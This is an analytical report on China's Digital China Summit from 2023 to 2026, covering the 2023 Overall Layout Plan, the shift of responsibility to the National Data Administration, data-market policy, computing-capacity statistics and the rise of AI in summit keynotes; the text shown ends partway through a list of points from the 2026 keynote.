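# The Digital China Summit since the 2023 Overall Layout Plan

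## The 2023 plan and how the sixth summit presented it

The Digital China Summit is a government conference and exhibition held annually since April 2018 in Fuzhou, the capital of Fujian province on China's south-east coast. Its subject is Digital China, the leadership's programme for digitising the economy, government, culture, society and environmental management. Central ministries and the Fujian government host the summit. Officials give speeches and release reports, companies exhibit products, and officials and companies sign investment agreements. In February 2023 the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the Overall Layout Plan for Digital China Construction (the plan). The organisers built the sixth summit, held two months later, around the plan.

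### Why Fuzhou, and what the summit is for

The Central Committee approved Fuzhou as the summit's permanent host city. The organisers' profile, Digital China Summit's *Summit Introduction*, lists four functions for the event: announcing policy on informatisation (the older official term for spreading information technology through the economy and government), displaying results, exchanging theory and practice in e-government and the digital economy, and cooperating. Chinese officials call these the "four platforms". The current English profile describes the fourth as "international cooperation", whereas the Chinese text in the 2026 programme book, Digital China Summit's *大会简介* (2026), gives the narrower aim of gathering global forces to help build Digital China.

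Xi Jinping has sent the summit two congratulatory letters. The first is dated 22 April 2018, the opening day of the first summit, and China Electronics News' *敏锐抓住信息化发展历史机遇 自主创新推进网络强国建设* (2018) includes its full text. The organisers count the second letter but don't give its date. An earlier version of their profile, the *Summit Introduction*, written after seven editions, already mentions two letters, so the second most likely went to one of the summits between 2019 and 2024.

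In the 2018 letter, Xi wrote that he had launched "Digital Fujian" in 2000, while working in the province, and that Fujian had made great progress since. State media give more detail. Huanqiu's *习近平:从“数字福建”到“数字中国”*, from the time of the third summit in 2020, opens with Wang Qinmin, a vice-president of Fuzhou University recently back from abroad, whose letter proposing the project reached Xi, then the provincial governor. 王, 张 and 周 (2026), in *“数字福建”照见“数字中国”*, add that Xi replied on 12 October 2000 with a full page of comments and offered to chair the leading group himself. One participant recalled that colleagues first thought "digital Fujian" meant the statistics in officials' reports, since the Chinese word for "digital" also means "figures". Xi used the phrase "Digital China" at the World Internet Conference in 2015, and it appeared in the report to the Party's 19th Congress two years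 later.

The dates and the committee work are plausible, but there is more reason to doubt the foresight, since the people praising it are state journalists writing about the sitting general secretary. Pacific Forum (2023), a foreign-policy institute in Honolulu, also traced Digital China from Fujian to national policy, but took it as evidence of geopolitical ambitions that go beyond the Indo-Pacific. The story is also useful to Fujian. On the eve of the sixth summit, the provincial Party secretary, Zhou Zuyi, told visiting company heads that the province was the intellectual source and practical starting point of Digital China and asked them to invest more there, although attracting investment to Fujian is not one of the summit's four stated functions.

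### What the plan contains

News of the plan came out on 27 February 2023, but the full text apparently did not. The version on 12371.cn, the Party's website for its members, *中共中央 国务院印发《数字中国建设整体布局规划》* (2023), is a news report in which many paragraphs open with a variant of "the Plan points out". The English version by Webster, Neville and colleagues (2023), in *Translation*, at Stanford University, comes from a dispatch by the state news agency Xinhua on the central government's website. The data bureau of Xuancheng, a city in Anhui province, filed Xinhua's *《数字中国建设整体布局规划》* (2023) under the plan's own title and with an index number, but that page also contains the dispatch. A longer document may well have gone to ministries and provinces, perhaps with a division of tasks. Public quotations of the plan, including those in this report, therefore come from Xinhua's account of it.

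The plan's structure is called the 2522 framework because it has two foundations, five fields of application, two capabilities and two environments.

The plan's two foundations are digital infrastructure and a system of data resources. For infrastructure, the authorities are to build 5G and gigabit fibre networks together, spread the newer internet addressing standard, IPv6, and use the Beidou satellite navigation system widely. They are also to arrange data centres, supercomputing centres and "intelligent computing centres" in a sensible hierarchy, with eastern and western regions complementing each other. For data, the plan calls for management bodies at every level of government, pooled public data, and national databases in areas such as public health, science and education. It also calls for property rights in commercial data, pricing methods, and a rule for sharing income according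 to the value each party's data contributes.

The five fields follow the Party's standing division of national life into economy, politics, culture, society and "ecological civilisation", its term for environmental policy.

- In the economy, the aim is internationally competitive clusters of digital industry, and the use of digital technology in seven sectors from agriculture to energy. Platform companies are to develop in a "regulated and healthy" way.
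- Politics comes down to administration: government systems that connect with each other, share data on demand and let a citizen settle one matter in one go.
- Culture covers a national database of Chinese culture, and also guidance to platforms and users to produce "positive and healthy" online content.
- Under society come the national education platform, online hospitals and digital services for villages.
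- Environmental management is to make use of a single map of natural resources and of digital twins of river basins, that is, computer models that mirror a river system for water management.

The two capabilities are technological innovation and security. For innovation, the plan combines two approaches that can conflict, a "new whole-nation system" for mobilising resources behind core technologies and a leading role for companies. Security covers cybersecurity law, data protection graded by the data's importance, and monitoring with early warning. The two environments are domestic and international. The domestic work consists of legislation, technical standards and tighter control of online content, including the existing Qinglang and Jingwang clean-up campaigns. The international work consists of the Digital Silk Road, participation in bodies from the United Nations to the BRICS group,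 and helping to write rules for cross-border data.

Much of the plan was under way before 2023. The published text contains many instructions to "deepen" or "thoroughly implement" existing programmes, such as the digital culture strategy and the digital villages campaign. As the words "overall layout" in the title suggest, the plan is new mainly because it brings policies that had developed in separate ministries into one scheme. The term "artificial intelligence" does not appear in the published text.

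### Aims without numbers, and how officials are to meet them

The plan calls for China to make "important progress" by 2025 and to have an integrated way of working, with links across departments and between levels of government. The 2025 goals also include one or two for each part of the framework: infrastructure is to connect efficiently, the value of data is to be "effectively released", digital culture is to reach a new level, and technological innovation is to achieve major breakthroughs. By 2035 China's level of digitalisation is to be among the highest in the world, with progress across the five fields better coordinated.

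None of these goals has a figure attached. The 2035 ranking and the claim to world leadership in applied innovation by 2025 come closest to being testable, but Xinhua's account does not identify an index or a list of comparison countries for either. The goals are therefore hard to fail, because an official can report more base stations or more data as progress without having to show that the amount was enough.

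Enforcement of the plan depends more on organisation than on targets. The Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, a Party body under Xi, is to coordinate, plan and supervise implementation. Local Party committees' own cyberspace commissions are to put digital development high on the local agenda. The authorities are also to monitor and evaluate the development of Digital China. Performance in this work is to serve as "a reference" in assessing the Party and government officials concerned.

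That last provision matters because assessment feeds into promotion, but a reference is weaker than a scored indicator. The published account includes no weighting, threshold, penalty or budget. On funding, it gives only a general instruction to coordinate existing funds, steer bank lending and encourage private capital. The pressure on a city's Party secretary would depend on the indicators that evaluators chose afterwards.

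The plan names the summit under "a good atmosphere", the last of its five headings on implementation, after leadership, mechanisms, funding and talent. It requires officials to run the Digital China Summit and other major events well, and to hold high-level competitions, so that the idea of digitalisation takes root and the whole of society pays attention and joins in. The plan treats the summit as a way of building public support, whereas the organisers put the release of policy first among the summit's four functions.

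### The sixth summit, 27–28 April 2023

The sixth summit's theme was "Speed up the building of Digital China, advance Chinese-style modernisation". The Fuzhou daily 海峡都市报, in *第六届数字中国建设峰会开幕* (2023), described the event's "main line" as publicising and implementing the 2023 plan. This helps to explain why Li Shulei, a Politburo member and head of the Party's Publicity Department, gave the keynote. Li's predecessor in that department, Huang Kunming, gave the keynote at the first summit.

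Xinhua's *China holds summit to boost digital development* (2023) lists the sixth summit's six hosts in the official order: the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet; the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the central economic planning ministry; the ministries of science and of industry; the commission that supervises centrally owned state companies; and the Fujian government. Listing the CAC first fits the plan, because its director, Zhuang Rongwen, also ran the office of the Party commission in charge of coordination. The order changed in 2024, after a new National Data Administration took over part of this work.

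*Nation to beef up efforts on digital technologies* (Fan and Hu, 2023) reports that Li Shulei asked for more digital infrastructure, greater capacity for independent innovation and breakthroughs in core technologies. Li also emphasized data elements, the policy term for data as a factor of production alongside land, labour and capital, and the need for better systems to manage them. In a speech five years earlier, Huang had urged breakthroughs in core technologies, better infrastructure, a bigger digital economy and more benefit from data resources, according to Newsgd's *Highlights of First Digital China Summit in Fuzhou, SE China* (2018). The two lists are nearly identical. On this evidence, the plan did not change what the leadership's speakers were asking for, though it gave them a framework to cite and a more settled vocabulary for data.

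The other speakers kept to their own departments' concerns. Zhuang wanted easier circulation of data and new standards for governing it, along with data security and the protection of personal information, a phrase that does not appear in Xinhua's account of the plan. Xu Xiaolan, a vice-minister of industry, talked about resilient supply chains and industrial clusters. Wang Qinmin, who wrote the Digital Fujian proposal and was by then a retired vice-chairman of China's top political advisory body, also spoke.

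The United Nations had a different emphasis. In his address to the summit, *6th Digital China Summit*, the UN official Li Junhua (2023) invited the audience to contribute to a global digital compact then in preparation. The compact was expected to cover topics including human rights online, people's choice over how others use their data, and avoiding a fragmented internet. The plan's international chapter includes a role for UN forums, but the published text does not mention human rights, and the domestic chapter's campaigns to "purify" cyberspace run counter to the compact's emphasis on them.

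The organisers described the programme with their own formula, "1+3+N", according to China Daily's *Fuzhou hosting sixth Digital China Summit* (2023). The "1" stood for the forums: the opening, the main forum and 20 sub-forums, on subjects that included data resources, digital government, artificial intelligence and the Digital Silk Road. The "3" stood for two exhibitions, one of achievements and one of products for sale, and an innovation contest. The "N" covered everything else, from industry conferences on cloud computing to evening talks by the Min River.

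Some of the "N" was plainly for the public. Fuzhou offered 80 digital experiences in its streets and handed out small gifts of digital yuan, the central bank's electronic currency. The organisers also launched a national month of digital skills training, which fits the plan's instruction to build digital literacy across the whole population. The main example of policy release, the first of the four functions, was the annual progress report, *数字中国发展报告（2022年）* (2023), the Digital China Development Report for 2022. Its summary opens with the plan and the 2522 framework, then turns to statistics for 2022, which had ended before the plan came out.

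The summit's contest and prizes were separate. More than 27,000 people entered the Digital China Innovation Contest, which had nine tracks. The prizes went to work from the achievements exhibition. 海峡都市报 reported that 166 organisations submitted 549 entries for them. According to the paper, a panel of more than twenty specialists, led by members of China's national academies, narrowed these in three rounds to three lists of ten winners.

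The criteria were close to the plan's priorities. For the "ten hard-core technologies", the judges looked for work on "chokepoint" technologies, those for which China depends on foreign suppliers. The winners included MindSpore, an open-source framework for developing AI models. The "ten best solutions" had to be easy to copy elsewhere, and one was a command platform for a "digital battlefield". Digital inclusion was the criterion for the third list, which featured Tencent's AI hearing aid for older people. The organisers had started the selection a year earlier, at the fifth summit, according to Digital China Summit's *数字中国建设成果展览会有关情况*, so the plan cannot have been the reason for it. Since exhibitors nominated their own work, the lists are better evidence of what the organisers wished to promote than of the state of Chinese technology.

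### From the framework to the exhibition halls

The achievements exhibition, open from 26 to 30 April, is the clearest example of the summit following the plan's text. Xinhua's *China to hold annual summit to promote digital development* (2023) reported that the CAC's deputy head, Cao Shumin, told a press conference on 3 April that the exhibition would cover 11 "fronts" highlighted in the plan. China Daily's *Exhibition in Fuzhou showcases China's achievements in digitalization* (2023) lists all 11, and they match the framework one for one.

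| Part of the 2522 framework | Element in the plan | Front at the exhibition |
|---|---|---|
| Two foundations | Digital infrastructure | Infrastructure |
| | Data resource system | Resources |
| Five fields | Economy | Economy |
| | Politics | Government affairs |
| | Culture | Culture |
| | Society | Society |
| | Ecological civilisation | Ecological civilisation |
| Two capabilities | Technological innovation | Technology innovation |
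| | Security | Security |
| Two environments | Domestic | Governance |
| | International | International cooperation |

The organisers in effect laid out the exhibition according to the plan's table of contents. Its areas match the plan's 11 parts (2+5+2+2) in both number and order. Two labels differ, with "government affairs" replacing politics and "governance" replacing the domestic environment, but the plan's detailed chapters already use these narrower names.

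It is less certain how closely the exhibits behind the signs matched the plan. *Digital China Summit starts up in Fuzhou* (Deng, 2023) counted 320 exhibiting departments, companies and institutions from 28 provinces, cities and regions, but did not break them down by front. The objects in the press photographs include a modular server, a vehicle controlled remotely over 5G, and a cup of coffee that a visitor had bought with digital yuan. The server belongs under infrastructure, while the coffee could go under economy or society. The summit opened only two months after the plan was released, so exhibitors can hardly have developed much in response to it. For the most part they brought what they already had, and the organisers sorted it under the new headings.

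The summit later dropped the headings but kept the reference to the plan. The 2026 programme book still describes the plan as the "fundamental guide" for the exhibition, though it puts two words of the plan's title in the wrong order. The halls, however, have five sections instead of eleven, including one for artificial intelligence.

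## Data as an economic resource, and the change of host in 2024

When the sixth summit opened in April 2023, the host listed first was about to lose much of its responsibility for Digital China. On 7 March, eight days after news of the plan came out, the government had proposed a new agency, the National Data Administration (NDA), to the national legislature. The NDA opened in October 2023 and took a leading part in the next summit.

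### From the internet regulator to the economic planners

DigiChina's *Establishing the National Data Administration (March 2023)* (2023) translates the proposal to create the NDA and the official explanation of it. The CAC, which is also the office of the Party's Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, handed the NDA the work of drafting programmes for Digital China and coordinating smart cities, digital public services, and the sharing of important information between departments and industries. The NDRC handed over planning for the digital economy, the national big data strategy, the basic rules for data and the layout of digital infrastructure. Because the NDRC manages the NDA, its duties went to a subordinate, while the CAC's went to another part of the state.

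According to the explanation, existing arrangements for data security, data supervision within each industry and digital government would stay broadly stable. Roughly, the NDA took over the development and use of data, and the CAC kept its work on security and online content. Xu (2023), in *What does China’s newly launched National Data Bureau mean to China*, reported that the wider reorganisation that spring was commonly read as a tightening of Party control over key sectors. Responsibility for Digital China, however, moved from a Party commission's office to a government agency.

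The plan had given overall coordination to the commission itself. Since the reform took duties only from the commission's office, the commission seems to keep that authority on paper, with the NDA doing the planning beneath it. The CAC's continuing role is easier to see. CSET's *Three-Year Action Plan for "Data Factor of Production ×"*, a Georgetown University translation of the NDA's main action plan, lists the CAC as the plan's second author. The CAC also still co-organised the NDA's national data contest in October 2026, according to 河南日报's *2026年“数据要素×”大赛全国总决赛颁奖仪式在青岛举办* (2026). These joint listings suggest that the NDA consults the CAC, but they are weak evidence that the CAC or the commission directs the work.

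The summit's list of hosts changed to match. In the table, the 2024 order comes from Xinhua's *Annual summit on China's digital development to be held* (2024), and the 2026 order comes from the summit's website, Digital China Summit's *Digital News* (2026).

| Place in the list | 2023 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CAC | NDRC | NDRC |
| 2 | NDRC | NDA | NDA |
| 3 | Science ministry | CAC | CAC |
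| 4 | Industry ministry | Science ministry | Industry ministry |
| 5 | State assets commission | State assets commission | Fujian government |
| 6 | Fujian government | Fujian government | |

The NDA's head, Liu Liehong, announced the 2024 summit to the press, whereas the CAC's deputy head had announced the previous year's. The keynote speaker was Ding Xuexiang instead of the Party's publicity chief. Ding is a vice-premier and a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's highest body.

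### Why data counts as a factor of production

China added data to its official list of factors of production in 2019 and 2020. According to the NDA's action plan (Chinese text in 宣城市数据资源局, *“数据要素×”三年行动计划（2024—2026年）*, 2024), data brings increasing returns and costs little to reuse. Unlike a tonne of steel, a city's traffic records can serve a bus company, an insurer and a mapmaker at once, and may be worth more to all of them when combined with weather data. Officials call this the multiplier effect, which is why the action's name, "Data Elements ×", includes a multiplication sign.

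The same qualities make data hard to sell. A buyer can't judge a dataset without seeing it, and after seeing it may no longer need to pay. The seller can't easily stop the buyer from passing on copies. Several parties may also have a claim to the same records, as a driver, a haulage firm and a vehicle maker do to a lorry's movements. A market in data therefore needs more groundwork than a market in steel. *Data management key to smart city success* (Fan and Hu, 2024) reports that Liu named property rights, circulation and trading, revenue distribution, and security governance as four parts of this groundwork at the 2024 summit.

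A Party and government document of December 2022 separates the rights to hold data, to process and use it, and to market products made from it, rather than defining who owns the data outright. A company can therefore sell an analysis without owning the records behind it.

Data circulation depends partly on data exchanges, which are officially backed marketplaces, and partly on technology. *Guidelines for National Data Infrastructure Construction* (CSET translation, 2025) sets out common catalogue identifiers, identity registration and interfaces so that organisations can find and use each other's data. The authorities are to test approaches until 2026, build at scale in 2027 and 2028, and have the main structure in place by 2029. CSET notes in its introduction that the guidelines do not identify the ministries responsible for carrying them out.

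The plan's rule of sharing revenue by contribution is hard to apply because how much a party's data contributed often becomes clear only after someone has used it. The market also excludes some of the most valuable data for security and privacy reasons. MERICS's *China activates data in the national interest* explains that the Data Security Law supports exchanges on condition that nobody trades data deemed sensitive for national security or the public interest, or information that identifies individuals.

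### The seventh summit, 24–25 May 2024

The 2024 summit's theme was "Unleash the value of data elements, develop new quality productive forces". "New quality productive forces", a phrase Xi introduced in late 2023, means growth driven by advanced technology. The organisers named three focuses: data as a new factor of production, the plan's two foundations, and the use of new digital technology across the economy and society. The plan's other nine parts had no focus of their own, though China Daily's *Digital China Summit to foster new quality productive forces* still described the event as centred on carrying out the plan. The number of sub-forums fell from 20 to 13.

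The front page of 海峡都市报 (2024) has the fullest account of Ding's speech, much of which restates the 2023 plan. Ding called Digital China an important engine of Chinese modernisation, as the plan's opening does. He also asked for breakthroughs in core technologies, the joint building of 5G and gigabit fibre, data property rights and revenue sharing, and a part in writing rules on cross-border data. All of these requests have counterparts in the plan.

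Three points in Ding's speech were new, or at least newly prominent. He told officials to carry out the AI Plus action, a programme for applying AI across industries that the government had first proposed that March. He tied digitalisation to new quality productive forces, a phrase coined after the plan appeared. He also asked for full reform of the "market-based allocation" of data and told officials to release its value by every possible means. Ding was now treating data, one of the plan's two foundations, as a source of growth as well. Foreign readers might have missed this, since Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier highlights high-quality development of digital economy* (2024) reports his remarks on innovation but does not mention data elements.

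### What the National Data Resource Survey found

At the summit's forum on data resources and security, a state research centre released a survey that quantified the problem. Global Times' *China launches nationwide data resource survey to promote digital economy* (2024) reported that the NDA, the CAC, the industry ministry and the police ministry had launched the survey in February 2024 to implement the plan. The full text, 国家工业信息安全发展研究中心's *全国数据资源调查报告（2023年）* (2024), describes China's data resources at the end of 2023 and explains the survey's method.

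The researchers used a model to estimate how much data China produces and stores, based on figures from equipment makers and 22 industry associations. They collected figures on computing capacity from more than 2,200 computing centres and on data trading from 27 data exchanges. For data use, they drew on evidence from government departments, universities, laboratories and 2,064 companies. Of the companies, 1,202 were leading firms in their regions, 94 were centrally owned state companies, and the rest sold data services. The sample therefore leans towards large and digitally advanced businesses.

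| Result for 2023 | What it measures | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2.9% | Data newly stored (0.95 zettabytes) as a share of data produced (32.85 zettabytes; one zettabyte is 10²¹ bytes) | Model |
| 38.93% | Companies' data that went unused for a year | Company survey |
| 17.9% | Products listed on exchanges that found a buyer | 27 exchanges |
| 8.3% | Large leading firms, among those digitising, that gained value from reusing data | Company survey |

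The first figure probably matters least, although it suggests the most waste. "Produced" covers data that people and machines create, copy, capture or consume, so it includes video that someone watches once and sensor readings that the next reading replaces. According to the survey, much of the discarded data has little value for reuse, but owners also discard some valuable data when storing it costs more than they expect to earn from it.

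The survey's summary and the newspapers gave the second figure as "about 40%" of all stored data, but the detailed results apply it only to companies. Even for companies, a year without use does not prove that the data is wasted, since firms keep tax records and backups that they may never need.

On the data exchanges, buyers outnumbered suppliers by 1.75 to one, yet more than four-fifths of the products went unsold. In consumer services, there were 2.4 buyers for each supplier, but fewer than one product in ten sold. There was demand for data, but apparently not for the products on offer. The average platform company moved 249 times as much data as the average leading firm, so a lot of data was circulating, much of it through the platforms' own services.

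The 8.3% figure bears most directly on the summit's theme, because the case for data as a factor of production rests on data being reusable at little cost. Some 96% of leading firms were using data somewhere in their business, but further use that adds value is rare. According to the survey, part of the problem lies within the firms, as 21.9% of the large ones had no data management system. New property rights and exchanges won't help a company that lacks such a system and doesn't know what data it has.

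"Unleashing the value of data" thus fairly described an unsolved problem. The organisers deserve credit for publishing such figures at their own event, although a new agency also has reason to start from a low baseline. Progress since then is hard to follow. *The Effects of Combined Policies Become Evident* (2025), an account of the next edition on the summit's website, says about 66% of leading firms had bought data, but it gives no new figure for unsold products or reuse.

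### From rules to a market, 2025–2026

Before the eighth summit, in April 2025, Liu reported that the authorities had published 21 policy documents on the four sets of rules since 2024. He also put the data market at more than 160 billion yuan (about $22 billion) in 2024, up over 30%, according to the Fujian provincial government's website. CTILS's *A Preliminary Discussion on International Rules for Data Trade* records that Liu had already given the same total on 10 January, as an expectation. That total is roughly 0.1% of China's GDP, which is small for something that policymakers rank with land and labour.

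By the end of 2025 the emphasis had moved from designing institutions to using them in the market, according to SESEC's *China Sets 2026 Key Work Agenda at National Data Working Meeting*. The NDA called 2026 the "year of releasing the value of data elements". Liu set out a "531" policy toolkit at an event in Fuzhou on the eve of the ninth summit. According to 数据猿's *拆解数字中国峰会* (2026), the 5 stands for institutions, facilities, applications, the market and industry, the 3 for the supports of technology, talent and standards, and the 1 for the priority of data for AI. The toolkit mostly organizes existing policies rather than adding new ones, much as the 2522 framework did for the plan.

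The "Data Elements ×" action, which runs from 2024 to 2026, has firmer targets than the plan. China Daily's *China to expand application scenarios for data elements* reported that the draft called for data industry growth of more than 20% a year, a doubling in the value of data transactions, and over 300 model applications. In June 2026 an NDA official reported 760 applications in 11 industries, according to Xinhua's *China sees accelerated growth in data value under three-year action plan* (2026). The NDA decides what counts as a model application, so the target of 300 was easy to beat.

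Doubling the value of transactions is a better test, and the action may well achieve it. The same official said that sales of companies' data products and services rose 39.8% in 2025. If that figure and the 30% for 2024 measure the same thing, the market grew by about 82% in two years, and another 10% in 2026 would complete the doubling.

The "authorised operation" of public data, in which a government body licenses an operator to develop products from its records, has also expanded. In the 2023 survey, 15 provincial-level data authorities were exploring it. By August 2026, 25 provinces had begun it in substance, and the national register held more than 300,000 data resources, products and services, according to 经济参考报's *国家数据局：规范开展公共数据授权运营* (2026). However, the register only shows what is on offer, and the exchanges' difficulty was with sales.

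### Outside assessments and the NDA's answer

Data exchanges had a poor record before the NDA existed. Liu and Wan, writing for the business outlet TMTPost, describe one that aimed to trade 10 billion yuan a day, cut its target to 1 billion a year, and later applied twice for bankruptcy and reorganisation. The China Project's *The Chinese government wants a data trading market* summarises a Peking University study that found exchanges handled only 4% of data trading in 2020 and 5% in 2021. The researchers blamed high compliance and transaction costs, and a rampant black market.

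More recent assessments are more favourable about the institutions than about data trading itself. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress and treats China as a rival, credits Beijing with getting its official exchange infrastructure adopted. But its *How China Is Turning Data into Capital* (2026) also finds that low-quality data is a problem and that private firms hesitate to join a state-led market five years after the crackdown on big technology companies.

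According to *China's Rush to Financialize Data Runs Ahead of the Market* (2026), from the Chinese outlet Caixin Global, data has no functioning secondary market and there is no reliable way to price it, so banks struggle to accept it as collateral on its own. The most active participants in data finance are local government financing vehicles, the companies through which local authorities borrow. They are drawn more by new credit than by the prospect of a data business, so some of the apparent demand for data as an asset is demand for loans. Regulators have paused new applications for securities backed by data assets.

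Liu acknowledged part of this in July 2026, when he named scattered systems, inconsistent standards and difficulty in sharing as problems, according to Yicai's *刘烈宏：行业数据价值释放进入纵深推进新阶段* (2026). He proposed two technical remedies, AI agents that fetch data from separate systems and common definitions that make differences in format matter less. He also promised specific measures for individual industries. In October the authorities set up a state-owned National Data Group and introduced a single national system for registering data property rights, which should help buyers check what a seller is entitled to sell.

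These steps address fragmentation and unclear rights. They do less about price, and a new state company is unlikely to reassure private firms that are wary of a state-led market. Businesses are partly working around the lack of prices. 王 (2026), in *山东狂揽7个一等奖，4赛道登顶！这场全国数据大赛在青岛收官*, reported that more than 60% of the entries at the national data contest in October used arrangements such as trading data for orders or services. Such barter puts data to use, but it leaves no public price for the next buyer or a bank to refer to. In November 2026 the NDA announced a new three-year round of "Data Elements ×".

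## Computing infrastructure and AI at the summits of 2024 to 2026

The 2023 Overall Layout Plan covered "intelligent computing", the official term for computing capacity suited to AI, but did not mention AI by name. At the sixth summit, AI was only one of many sub-forum subjects, and a few of the prizes went to AI. By the ninth summit, in April 2026, it was the main subject of the keynote. The industry ministry and five other bodies had issued an action plan for computing in October 2023, five months before the government proposed AI Plus.

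### East Data, West Computing

China's eastern cities produce and use most of its data, while the west has more land and cheaper electricity, much of it from wind, solar and hydropower. The East Data, West Computing project therefore sends computing work from the east to data centres in the west. Science and Technology Daily's *Action Plan to Build Digital China by 2025* (2025) describes the project as a network of eight national computing hubs and ten clusters of data centres.

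Distance limits which computing tasks can be done far from users, because light needs about 10 milliseconds to travel through 2,000 kilometres of optical fibre. The *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure*, issued by the industry ministry (MIIT) in October 2023, allowed delays on direct links between the hubs' clusters of up to 1.5 times the theoretical minimum, or about 15 milliseconds on such a route. That delay hardly matters for storing records or for training an AI model, which can take weeks. For factory control, financial trading and online games, the ministry wanted "edge" computing in small facilities close to the user. It also told officials to concentrate new AI centres in the western hubs and in places with an established AI industry.

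The same document called for closer scrutiny of new projects in areas where equipment filled fewer than half of the racks. Some regions had evidently built ahead of demand. The national integrated computing network is supposed to remedy this by letting customers anywhere use spare capacity in any connected centre.

The network had its own session at the 2026 summit. CGTN (2026) reported that Liu Liehong described a shift from adding resources to making the whole system efficient, with customers ordering a task instead of renting particular machines. By the end of March 2026, a national monitoring and dispatch platform had connected 1,370 of the country's 1,880 EFLOPS of intelligent computing. The figure does not show how much work the platform sends between regions.

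Officials also cite the hubs' share of capacity. According to the Fujian government (2025), Liu said at the 2025 summit that the hubs were expected to account for more than 60% of the country's new capacity by the end of that year, and that green electricity was expected to supply over 80% of the power in new large data centres. By March 2026 the hubs had more than 80% of all intelligent computing. However, the eight hubs include Beijing and its surroundings, the Yangtze River Delta around Shanghai, and the Greater Bay Area around Hong Kong, so a new centre near Shanghai raises the hubs' share as much as one in Gansu does. The share therefore shows that building is concentrated in the designated places, but it does not show that computing has moved west.

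### What the capacity figures count

An EFLOPS is a quintillion floating-point operations per second, but those operations can use numbers of different lengths. Scientific work often needs 32-bit numbers (FP32) or longer, whereas 16-bit numbers (FP16) are precise enough for most AI. An AI chip can do several times as many operations per second in FP16 as in FP32, so its rating depends heavily on which format the official statistics use.

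| End of | Reported capacity (EFLOPS) | What it covers | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | over 180 | All computing | Probably FP32 |
| 2023 | 230 | All computing | Probably FP32 |
| 2024 | 280, including 90 for AI | All computing | FP32 |
| June 2025 | 788 | AI only | FP16 |
| December 2025 | 1,590 | AI only | FP16 |
| March 2026 | 1,880 | AI only | FP16 |
| June 2026 | 2,185 or 2,400 | AI only | FP16 |
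| September 2026 | 2,592 | AI only | Apparently FP16 |

The totals for 2022 to 2024 come from the yearly Digital China Development Reports. The National Data Administration's *数字中国发展报告（2024年）* (2025) specifies FP32, and the earlier totals probably use it too, since growth was steady up to 2024. The figure of 90 EFLOPS for AI comes from the industry ministry, and an article on the Fujian government's website gave it as part of the same 280 EFLOPS.

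Reported AI capacity rose almost ninefold in the first half of 2025, probably mostly because the precision used to measure it changed. The 788 EFLOPS in Huanqiu's *2025中国算力大会* (2025) fits the later figures rather than the earlier ones. Xinhua (2026) described the ministry's 2,185 EFLOPS for June 2026 as FP16 and as 177% higher than a year before, which implies about 788 EFLOPS in June 2025. Capacity measured at FP16 is still growing very fast. Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing expected to top 90 pct of total computing capacity* (2026) put the total at 2,592 EFLOPS by the end of September, up 146% in a year, with 52 facilities that each had more than 10,000 AI chips.

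The agencies' figures differ somewhat. The head of the National Institute of Data Development, the NDA's research institute, gave a figure of 2.4 million PFLOPS (2,400 EFLOPS) for the end of June 2026, according to the Internet Info Agency (2026). This is about 10% above the ministry's figure for the same date. The two bodies may well include different centres. Totals also depend on which devices and regions are counted. The older *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index*, from CAICT, a think tank under the industry ministry, estimated general-purpose computing from servers only, without personal computers or phones, and left out Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan.

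Capacity figures also do not show how much computing power is used. *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026) reports that the ministry put the overall utilisation rate of computing facilities at 71.4% in June 2026, without explaining whether that means racks with equipment in them or chips at work. If the rate is based on racks, it could include equipment whose chips are idle.

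In 2023 the industry ministry set a target for 2025 of more than 300 EFLOPS in total, with AI making up 35%. The total grew about 22% in 2024 to reach 280 EFLOPS, so reaching 300 in 2025 needed growth of only 7%. The official figures for the end of 2025 are in FP16 and cover AI alone, so they don't directly show whether China met the target. It almost certainly did, since the number of standard racks in use rose from 10.85 million in June 2025 to 13.73 million in December, according to CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026).

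The next target should also be easy to meet. TechNode's *China targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by 2030* (2026) reports the industry ministry's goal. To reach it, capacity would have to grow by about 37% a year from September 2026, roughly a quarter of the latest annual rate. A state researcher expects AI to make up more than 90% of all computing by 2030, up from about a third in 2024. If the forecast is in FP16, part of that rise may again come from the choice of precision, because AI chips speed up much more than ordinary servers when they use shorter numbers.

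### From AI Plus to the keynote

In his keynote on the data economy at the seventh summit, in May 2024, Ding Xuexiang made many requests, one of which was to carry out AI Plus. Xinhua's English report of the speech does not mention AI. The state telecoms companies were quicker to take up the theme. China Mobile held its own AI conference and enlarged its stand to 2,000 square metres, where a two-armed robot ground beans and brewed coffee, according to Fujian Daily's *中国移动乘“峰”逐浪 描绘“AI+”数字之美* (2024), a promotional page.

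The eighth summit, on 29 and 30 April 2025, marked 25 years since the start of Digital Fujian. The second half of its theme was "Empowering High-quality Development with Digital Intelligence" (Digital China Summit, 2025). "Digital intelligence" translates *shuzhi*, a compound of the Chinese words for "digital" and "intelligent", which officials can use to add AI to the older programme without renaming it.

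Vice-premier Zhang Guoqing called for the national computing network and faster implementation of AI Plus, but listed AI as one key technology alongside big data and blockchain. He spent as much of his reported speech on data property rights, revenue sharing and trading industrial data. Liu wanted data and AI to be more closely integrated. Wang Guangqian, a vice-chairman of China's top political advisory body, was more specific about the obstacles and called for breakthroughs in chips. The exhibits showed more progress than the speeches. The carmaker FAW, for example, launched OpenMind, an AI agent for running its business, built on an Alibaba model.

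The NDA announced a Digital China action plan for 2025 on 16 May, just over two weeks after the summit. Xinhua's *China releases plan to advance Digital China development* (2025) lists AI Plus among its eight areas of work, along with infrastructure, the data industry and digital skills. Unlike the 2023 plan, the action plan had numerical targets, but they were modest. One was the 300 EFLOPS. Another was for the core digital industries to exceed 10% of GDP, when the NDA had just reported that they were already at about 10%. The action plan matters more for giving AI its own heading in the yearly programme for Digital China than for its targets.

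The Chinese theme of the ninth summit, held on 29 and 30 April 2026, put innovation in *shuzhi* (digital-intelligent) technology ahead of building Digital China. The official English version uses only "digital technologies", so foreign readers would not have seen the shift in emphasis.

Ding's keynote made it plain. After an opening on Digital China as a strategic task, all five points in Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier stresses AI self-reliance, open cooperation* (2026) are about AI:

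- Chinese AI must find its own path and withstand outside pressure.
- Applications should drive development, through closer integration with the real economy.
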